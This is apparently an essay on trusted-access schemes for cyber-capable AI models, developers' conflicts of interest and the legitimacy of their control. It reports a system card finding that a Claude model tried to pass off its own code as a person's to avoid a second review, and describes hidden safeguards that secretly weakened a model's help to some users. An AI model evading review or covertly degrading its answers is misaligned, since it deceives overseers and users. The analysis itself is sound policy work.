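A developer has to keep revising the classification, because once an open-weight model has a restricted capability, attackers have it too, and the restriction mainly slows down defenders who obey it. Stanislav Fort's experiments suggest that this may already be true of finding some flaws, if not of exploiting them.

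Under differential access, the more dangerous a capability is, the more securely its users must be able to handle it. A small water utility with one overworked technician therefore gets access last, although it is among the easiest targets. Supporters suggest that such organisations could receive the results of the work instead of the model. A trusted company would attack the utility's systems with permission, then report what to fix.

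### Five attackers among fifty thousand applicants

Suppose 50,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. Even a good screening process that passes 98% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones would admit 5 malicious applicants and reject 999 honest ones, while keeping out the other 45 malicious applicants.

| | Admitted | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest applicants | 48,951 | 999 |
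| Malicious applicants | 5 | 45 |

The screening has worked well by most standards, since malicious people make up one in 1,000 applicants but only about one in 9,800 users. But about 96% of the people it refused were honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is malicious.

Whether five attackers are too many depends first on what each could do. Suppose the developer's monitoring stops, on average, four of the five before they cause harm. If the remaining attacker uses the model for a ransomware attack that costs its victims $2 million, five attackers would be tolerable, because the programme does more good than harm as long as each honest user gains at least $41 from it. If the capability could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, five would be far too many, because each honest user would have to gain about $2 million.

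These sums count only harm that the attackers could not have done with a free model.

The developer could also screen more strictly. If it passed only 80% of honest applicants and 2% of malicious ones, it would admit one attacker instead of five and refuse 9,990 honest people instead of 999. It would keep out four more attackers by refusing 8,991 more defenders. In the ransomware example, this is worthwhile only if each of those defenders loses less than about $178 from being refused. When the possible harm is a $100 billion disaster, that limit rises to almost $9 million, and strict screening is easy to justify.

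Admitting fewer people is a simpler way to reduce the risk, and it accounts for much of the safety of a short list. If only 500 people from the same population applied, the original screening would let in an attacker in about one of every twenty such programmes.

Attackers can also steal honest users' accounts. If they took over one account in 10,000, the programme would have about five more attackers, as many as the screening had missed. This is why OpenAI requires individual participants to sign in with a physical security key and cancels their approval if they stop using one.

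The 10% in the example is the hardest number to estimate, because a malicious applicant who passes looks like everyone else until caught. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Checks on identity and employment would not have stopped him, because his job was to work with anthrax. Developers can verify an applicant's identity and employer much more reliably than the applicant's intentions.

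### Trusted access compared with a licence

Governments face the same problem when they license dangerous work, and they give applicants more protection. A doctor who wants to practise in the United Kingdom applies to the General Medical Council, which has legal authority over the medical register. It publishes the qualifications it accepts, and many doctors trained abroad have to pass its exams. If it refuses an application, it must explain why, and the doctor can appeal to a panel and then to a court. A separate tribunal hears the most serious cases against registered doctors.

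In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can keep pathogens such as the Ebola virus. The FBI checks whether the law bars any person who would have access, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years, inspectors visit the laboratory, and anyone refused can appeal in writing.

| What a licence usually has | UK medical registration | US pathogen rules | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
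| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | Partly: account and age rules, then broad factors | Mostly: evidence listed by tier, but meeting it does not guarantee approval |
| Tested competence | Yes | The laboratory must ensure that staff have suitable training or experience | No test documented | Outside certificates can count towards Red Team Access; no test for Defense Access |
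| Reasons for refusal | Yes | The law sets the grounds | No details after a failed identity check | A general list of possible reasons |
| Appeal | To a panel, then a court | To the government department responsible | None documented; some applicants can retry | None documented; applicants can reapply after seven days |
| Independent board | Yes, for serious cases | No | None documented | None documented; the US government takes part in Specialized Access reviews |

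OpenAI's practice has also drifted from the principle it announced in April, when it promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Among other factors, it now considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that.

Developers have reasons for offering applicants fewer procedural protections than a licensing body does. A doctor struck off the register can't legally practise anywhere in the country, whereas someone OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic or use a public model. A decision within two days also helps a defender a lot, and a formal hearing would take much longer. If OpenAI explained exactly which check an applicant had failed, impostors would learn what to fake next time. These reasons become weaker if the leading developers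 all adopt similar rules, because a person refused by one would probably be refused by all.

Appeals can let in malicious applicants who were initially refused, a risk that supporters of appeals tend to overlook. In the screening example, suppose all 1,044 refused applicants appealed, and the reviewers admitted 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the malicious ones. About 899 honest people would get in, but the expected number of attackers with access would nearly double, from 5 to 9.5. Reviewers therefore need better evidence than the first decision relied on, such as an interview or a call to a former client.

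Unlimited reapplication makes it easier for malicious applicants to get access. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of approval each week, the chance of getting in within ten weeks would be about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a forged passport that fails once will probably fail again. But an applicant who can keep improving the forgery gains from every attempt, while an honest applicant who has no better documents to submit does not.

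Verification processes make mistakes, which is the best argument for allowing appeals despite the extra work. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check and then being told that the account might be ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff replied that they had no way to take the case further, consistent with the company's published rule that support cannot overturn a decision. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a licensing body would have had to hear it.

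### Qualified people without the right employer

Qualified people fit the criteria best if they work on a security team at an established company, which has certificates, a business registration and a lawyer to read the terms.

An independent security researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic and use Mythos to check whether a flaw is real. They can't apply for Red Team Access, however many exploits they have written, because it is open only to organisations. A testing firm can qualify if it has a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, so a researcher could set up a company, earn a credit in its name and apply with no more skill than before. Without a recent credit or accreditation, the new firm would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, which would rule out someone working alone.

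It is reasonable to prefer organisations because they can control their employees' devices and clients can sue them. Anthropic also requires the organisations' testers to have had background checks. But one person could arrange all of this, and the rules exclude individuals whether or not they have. At OpenAI, an individual researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on the newest models. Some people cannot get even that access. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi described himself as a certified hunter of software flaws whose identity check kept failing and restarting.

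A volunteer who maintains widely used software has a stronger claim to access than almost anyone, because one repair can protect millions of people. Anthropic names such volunteers among the intended users of Defense Access and accepts them as individuals, though they still need a paid plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers to ask for subsidies. However, credits don't give volunteers more time, and Project Glasswing has already produced more reports than maintainers can handle.

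Some maintainers also work under pseudonyms and would not want to send a company their passport. An AI developer that waived the identity check for them and relied only on their past contributions could give access to an attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan, for example, would have been an excellent candidate on that basis, after more than two years of useful work on xz Utils, a compression program used on many Linux systems. Jia Tan won the maintainer's trust and then planted a back door in the program, which an engineer discovered in 2024.

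A hospital in a poor country is an easy target for ransomware and may have no staff who can use an exploit-writing model. Anthropic accepts hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure for Defense Access if they meet its security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand it over. These are sensible concerns about a country, but the hospital cannot change them.

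The hospital would probably benefit more from a security firm's service than from its own account. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a client's systems, provided that the client receives only the finished work and has no access to the model. It aims to decide within about a week whether to approve such a service. This arrangement would protect the hospital while limiting use of the model to a firm that Anthropic has vetted. But somebody would still have to pay the firm, and its report would be of little use if the hospital had no one to fix the flaws.

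A security scientist at a rival AI company might be the best qualified of the four but have the most awkward application. Anthropic's published criteria don't exclude competitors, but the company treats some work on rival models as a danger in itself. *Made with Fable 5.1* warns that people can use thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities and then release the copy without adequate safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June models' safety documentation, lists work on frontier models, along with security and biology, among the subjects that overeager safeguards covered. Silicon Canals criticised the restriction on such work for being silent.

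Anthropic would have a conflict of interest if a scientist at a competing company applied for access to one of its restricted models. Keeping a dangerous capability from a careless competitor may well protect the public, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic refused without giving reasons, the scientist could not tell which of the two had mattered.

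## Whether developers can judge against their own interests

The case for developer control assumes that companies will put public safety ahead of their own gain. This is hard to check because many decisions to withhold a capability, such as denying it to a rival's scientist, serve both public safety and the company's gain.

In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In a release decision, the primary interest is public safety, and the secondary ones include revenue, reputation and a lead over competitors. People can have a conflict of interest even if it never affects their decisions. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would rule fairly.

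Under Anthropic's old safety policy, finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have forced the company to stop developing and releasing models. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's latest rewrite, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked those capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

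A conflict of interest can push a company towards releasing too much or too little. Suppose releasing a capability would bring $150 million in benefits, of which the developer keeps $50 million, and cause an expected $200 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $20 million. The developer gains $30 million by releasing it, while society loses $50 million. Now suppose the expected harm is only $50 million, and the developer would pay $5 million of it. Society would gain $100 million from the release, and the developer would gain $45 million. But if withholding the capability would win the developer $60 million of business from a rival, it earns more by withholding.

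### How a restriction can pay

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, as critics complained about GPT-2. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but accepts that Mythos was probably more capable and that the cautious release was justified. Tests by AISI and Epoch AI support that view. Since a true warning can also sell a product, a better test of motive is whether the company corrects claims that flatter it. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It admitted that its Firefox result relied mostly on two flaws, but its models rated many flaws as more serious than maintainers did.

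A company may also withhold a model because it lacks the computers to run it for everyone. Stratechery notes that demand for computing exceeds supply, and cites an estimate that a $200 Claude subscription buys $8,000 worth of use. That gives Anthropic a motive to withhold the model, but doesn't show that this was the reason. A company that was only short of computers could raise prices or cap use without vetting anyone. Anthropic opened the model to the public once it had safeguards, which fits its own explanation. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic had in April to rule out a shortage as the reason.

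Restricted access can favour large customers too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase, which any AI company would like to please. Amazon, another launch partner, has invested in Anthropic and runs many of its models. These companies also maintain software that millions of people depend on, which would be a legitimate reason to choose them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions concentrate power in a few firms, but does not accuse Anthropic of malice and allows that a temporary restriction may have been right. A better test is how Anthropic treats useful defenders who will never spend much. It has given money and credits to open-source projects, but its first list left out many academics and specialists.

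With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of businesses whose data it had promised not to store. It said it needed the data to catch people defeating its safeguards and would not train models on it. Stratechery suspected it eventually would. But in September, Axios reported that Anthropic had introduced a way to monitor business customers without storing their data. If Anthropic had mainly wanted the data, it would have had little reason to build this except to satisfy customers who had complained.

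### The hidden safeguards in Fable

The strongest evidence that a restriction might serve to hinder rivals comes from Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June. In the model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give less effective help to people developing frontier language models, including those designing specialised chips or systems for training a model across many computers.

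Fable's other new safeguards passed blocked requests to a weaker model and told the user, but these did neither. According to the original text, which Stratechery quotes, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by altering the user's prompt, by using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or by making small trained adjustments to the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or Fable had given deliberately weakened advice.

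Anthropic said it worried that it might speed up other developers whose systems were as risky as its own but had weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to stop those who would ignore the ban.

Many researchers were angry. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by September, objected to degrading research help "without telling the user", as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule. The company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, he wrote, while everyone else should have access, so that the frontier would not advance. He had noticed a real asymmetry, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes examples of its own staff using Mythos 5 in AI development. (In November Amodei suggested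 a rule closer to Howard's, under which every company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.)

Anthropic backed down on 10 June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Fable would now visibly hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal.

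*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company gave a fuller explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. With a hidden one, the company could target it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few mistaken blocks. This is plausible, but it means that Anthropic deceived some users partly to save time. It had been more careful about the model's reaction. Before the launch, staff interviewed Claude models about the planned safeguards and worked through Mythos 5's main concerns.

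Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic kept it, noting that other companies have similar terms and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. The revised system card refers to the original measures in one heading as "competitive use safeguards".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some were competitive, but made a serious mistake by hiding it. The competitive reasons probably mattered. Anthropic said it feared careless developers, but its safeguards selected requests by subject, so they would have hindered a rival with excellent precautions as much as a careless one. Checking each rival's precautions would be difficult, but if Anthropic offered to exempt any developer that passed an independent check,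 that would be good evidence that safety was its main reason.

### The pressure to release too early

Delaying a release is expensive for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion by August. The May figure is about $900 million a week. If a public version of Mythos would have raised revenue by 10%, Anthropic lost roughly $800 million in revenue over the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable. The loss was much smaller if Anthropic had no spare computers to serve the extra customers.

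Planning to sell shares adds to the pressure, because investors want to see growth. Axios noted that Anthropic was perhaps a week from publishing its prospectus when it loosened Fable's safeguards in September, while OpenAI, which was tightening its limits on Astra, was further from selling shares. The timing looks bad for Anthropic, but honest users also benefit when a filter blocks fewer harmless requests by mistake. To tell whether the filter got better or just weaker, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

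VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Their warning is more credible because employees who own shares would lose money if their companies acted on it.

### Promises that developers have revised

A company can try to protect its judgement from such pressure by making promises in advance. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if a model became dangerously capable before the matching safeguards were ready. It has revised the policy eight times. The main changes, taken from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from outside analysis, made some parts of the policy stricter and others looser.

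| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Outside experts comment on assessments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; some stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Risk reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
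| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Anthropic loosened some of its rules at times that were convenient for it. It lengthened the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed work. In the same month that it first applied its security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic was changing rules that it had to meet itself.

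Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, so crossing a threshold did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the old policy's safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Above all, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

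In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI write that they disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3 did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

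Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it makes no promise for a close race against careless competitors, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI took a similar position in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

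This reasoning may be correct, but it greatly weakens the premise that developers will put public safety first, because Anthropic makes the strongest precautions depend on what its competitors do. Karnofsky himself imagined regulators concluding from the new policy that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and wrote that this was true.

The policy had little to do with the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Williams and Freund note that version 3 removed the references to cyber operations, and none of the thresholds in the July version covers hacking. Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, but the policy would not have prevented a less cautious decision.

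### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. In August 2026 he added that an AI agency would make models wait for approval while China's developers carried on.

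Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, at August's rate, while a startup with $10 million in annual sales would spend half of its revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls such rules "barriers to entry".

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August he said that the company tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

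The exemption addresses the complaint about startups but not every complaint about competition. For a company with $600 million in revenue, the same $5 million would be about 0.8% of revenue, roughly a hundred times Anthropic's share. Rules can also favour one way of releasing models over another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, a large company that publishes its weights could not comply, and an exemption for small companies would not help it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but the specific rules Anthropic supports will be better evidence of this than its general statements.

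The people making these arguments have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports the investor's defence of Anthropic, in which his firm has a stake. The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If so, the warnings hurt Anthropic's business too, though they might still give it an advantage over its competitors. Amodei attributes the public's hostility to a lack of trust, and says the fairest criticism is that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

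### Which sacrifices count as evidence

An action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would probably not have taken it. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere company would take a certain step nine times in ten. If an insincere company would take it six times in ten, seeing the step raises the chance that the company is sincere to only 60%. If an insincere company would take it one time in ten, the chance rises to 90%.

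A company's support for regulation is weak evidence that it can judge against its own interests if legislators are unlikely to act, or if the company already does what the law would require. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety protocols, which Anthropic had done since 2023. Better evidence comes from Massachusetts, where Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests every six months, with penalties and lawsuits by the state's attorney general. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these. Companies rarely ask for laws that make them easier to sue, although strict rules might still cost Anthropic less than they cost its competitors.

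Amodei gives no figure for the revenue that Anthropic lost by turning away firms under Chinese control. The policy also pleases American officials who worry about China, so a company that was only pretending to act against its interests might have done the same. Holding back Mythos is stronger evidence if Anthropic had enough computers to sell it widely. OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Both companies lost time in a race, although any company in OpenAI's position would have wanted to look responsible.

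Unfavourable findings are convincing when they don't also advertise the model. Anthropic's warning that an unguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers also shows customers how powerful the model is. But the same system card reports that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that Claude once tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. Those findings don't make the model more appealing, so they are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though it may have left out worse ones.

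Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was probably its most expensive stand. In 2025 the two had a $200 million agreement. Anthropic then refused terms that would have let the department use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. A company that was only posing would be unlikely to pick this fight with so large a customer. But Anthropic knew what it was refusing, whereas the pressure Karnofsky describes is harder to resist because it affects how people read a test result before they realise there is a sacrifice to make.

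## Whether expertise gives a right to decide

The last premise in the case for developers is that whoever is best placed to judge a danger should decide what to do about it. Even if a frontier developer's staff had no conflict of interest and judged every danger correctly, they would still need to defend this premise, because knowing what should happen doesn't by itself give anyone the right to make it happen.

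People may call a decision legitimate because it turns out well, because those affected accept it, or because whoever made it had the right to make it. These reasons are easy to confuse, but only the third is legitimacy in the strict sense. A stranger who breaks into a hospital's network to repair a dangerous flaw has no right to do so, even if the repair works and the patients thank her. When a court acquits a guilty man after a fair trial, its decision is legitimate despite the bad result and any public anger, because the court had the right to decide the case.

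Philosophers have mostly studied the right to decide in states. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* divides this right into legitimacy and authority. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands create duties. When Anthropic refuses a security researcher access to Mythos, it doesn't command her to do anything, and she can build a similar tool herself without disobeying anyone. A developer that withholds a capability therefore needs less justification than a state does. But its decision still affects people who had no part in it, and they can ask why the developer got to make it.

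### What makes the expert the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, calls the step from "knows best" to "should decide" the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate about ignorant voters in Cato Unbound (2006), he compared it to reasoning, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but denies that authority follows from this.

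The argument needs another premise to connect knowledge with power, such as that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tests this premise by replacing economists with Catholics. If it were true, people would only have to settle whether Catholicism was true to find out whether Catholics had a right to rule, and if Catholics were powerful enough, they would be the only ones who had to be convinced. He proposes instead that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

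Estlund thinks claims to general political expertise fail this test. Experts may share some trait that distorts their judgement, such as class or religion. Researchers can correct for the traits they know about, but a reasonable person can suspect there are others.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview can build working attacks would probably meet Estlund's standard, because AISI tested the model and nobody has to take the company's word for it. The company's claim to have chosen the right partners is easier to dispute. A reasonable person might suspect that people at a San Francisco AI company think first of the software they use themselves. On Estlund's view, the critic doesn't have to prove that this bias exists.

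The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), arguing that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Numbers alone are a poor reason, but Estlund doesn't rely on them. He thinks a democratic procedure has authority because it tends to do better than chance and because reasonable people can accept it, much as they accept trial by jury. Being sure that a jury convicted the wrong man doesn't give a prison guard the right to release him.

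Another reply comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose argument Caplan praised in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that incompetence disqualifies people from having power over others, without claiming that competence entitles anyone to it. A developer could use this argument against legislators who don't know what an exploit is. But if the legislators are unfit to decide, it doesn't follow that the developer may decide instead, and legislators can hire people who understand exploits.

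*Estlund on Epistocracy* objects that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of rule by experts, and offers a more modest reason to doubt such rule. The available options can depend on who decides, and a mediocre choice among good options may be better than the best choice among bad ones. This applies well to Project Glasswing, where Anthropic could choose only among organisations it was able to vet and supply. A government might choose less skilfully, but it could also order hospitals to install patches and pay for the work.

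### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory gives experts a stronger claim to authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues for what he calls the service conception, which holds that an authority exists to serve the people under it. On this view, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Getting the right answer must also be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. A mountain guide therefore has authority over a climber's route across a glacier, but not over whom the climber should marry.

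A hospital already has reason to keep attackers out of its systems. If Anthropic tells it to repair a certain flaw within two days, and its staff can't judge the flaw, they will probably protect patients better by complying. On Raz's view, that can be enough to give Anthropic authority over the repair, without any vote. But Anthropic has this authority only where it knows more than the people it instructs. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Likewise, a researcher who has spent twenty years on insulin pumps may owe Anthropic no deference about them.

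Withholding the model is harder to justify this way, because refusing the researcher does not help her with her own work. Anthropic could answer that she also has reason not to endanger strangers, that someone might steal her account, and that the company understands that risk better than she does. This is a good answer if Anthropic has examined her security, but a poor one if a rule excludes all individuals, however careful they are.

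Raz's theory also requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory for this requirement in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the requirement is right, any developer that keeps its evidence secret will have difficulty meeting it. The hospital that had to choose between experts on the withheld cryptographic weaknesses could not reliably judge which of them was right. *Authority and Expertise* develops a related objection to expert rule in politics. An expert is little help to a citizen who would find it as hard to identify and follow the right expert as to solve the original problem. Citizens may also have good reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert has authority over them all.

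Critics also object that the service conception cannot explain why democratic decisions have authority (Rondel 2012, *Raz on Authority and Democracy*; *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*). If a company and a parliament issued the same sensible rule, and people did equally well by following either, the test would seem to give both rules the same authority, though most people think the parliament's rule has more.

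Raz also makes a distinction that may suit Anthropic better than the service conception does. He points out in *The Morality of Freedom* that someone who locks up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public may be justified, but does not exercise authority over them. Withholding Mythos was similar, because Anthropic prevented people from using the model instead of telling them not to. Anthropic could have been justified in April without having authority over anyone. But that kind of justification depends on the emergency and weakens once someone with a better claim to decide is ready to act.

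### The kindly master

Estlund and Raz both ask when one person should obey another. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is concerned with dependence, which can exist even if nobody gives an order. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One party dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never uses that power.

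Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker is free to speak only because the employer allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit attributed the same complaint to the American colonists of the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the hated Stamp Act but also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, which Pettit described as being "a kindly boss".

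*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this tradition to technology companies and also argues that power can make people unfree even when nobody exercises it. Someone can therefore think well of a developer's motives and still object to its power. The investor Gavin Baker did so in September, saying that Amodei was surely sincere about his proposals for regulation but adding, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence" (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

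For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. He doesn't count every imbalance of power as a serious wrong, and he thinks people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them. A security chief whose team relies on Mythos might not have that protection. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion", so she has a reason to hesitate before criticising the company in public, even if it has never punished a critic. She would have less reason to worry if she could easily switch to an equally good model from a competitor.

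Pettit's definition of interference also partly supports developers, because a company that has never offered someone a product has not removed an option. His account therefore applies more clearly to people who already depend on a model than to those who never had it. It also applies to the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, since Anthropic planned to give some researchers worse help than they thought they were getting. That was misrepresentation, and no rule outside the company prevented it.

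A company could try to reduce its discretion by writing rules for itself and explaining its decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) accepts that fair corporate procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that authorization has to come from a political community. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) considers the reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully, and answers that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". On Pettit's theory, a promise is also only a weak check on a company that can rewrite it, and Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times.

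The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or having a lower standing than another person. As Pettit reads him, subordination depends partly on how the parties regard the relationship, so the stronger one could presumably end it by refusing to use or endorse its power. On that view, Amodei's statement that he is uncomfortable with private control might matter, but for Pettit it changes nothing as long as his company keeps the power.

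### A company's right not to sell

Developers have a better defence than their expertise, which is that a company may decline to sell what it has made and owes nobody access. Estlund denies that knowing better could justify "your coercing me to obey". This defence avoids much of his objection because declining to sell coerces no one, though a government would be coercing the company if it forced a sale.

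Robert Nozick gave a well-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A medical researcher who creates a new drug and sells it only on his own terms makes no one worse off, because without him there would be no drug. Similarly, a hospital that was refused Mythos Preview in April 2026 had the same software and staff as in March. Pettit includes entering contracts among the basic liberties, which also seems to support people who would rather not enter one.

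Ownership is a much better defence for withholding a capability than for releasing one. A pharmacist may refuse to sell poison but needs legal permission to sell it, because the sale endangers people who are not party to it. Ownership could therefore justify Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April, but it would not settle whether the company was entitled to release Fable 5 in June.

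Nozick's researcher also differs from an AI developer because the researcher did not spread the disease, whereas frontier developers compete to build models that can attack software. Anthropic predicted that others would soon match Mythos Preview, and a few intruders reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. If hospitals face more danger because these companies exist, a hospital without access may be worse off than if nobody had built the model. Anthropic could reply that OpenAI would have had a similar model within weeks. But each developer could say the same about the others, and then none of them would be responsible for the danger they create together.

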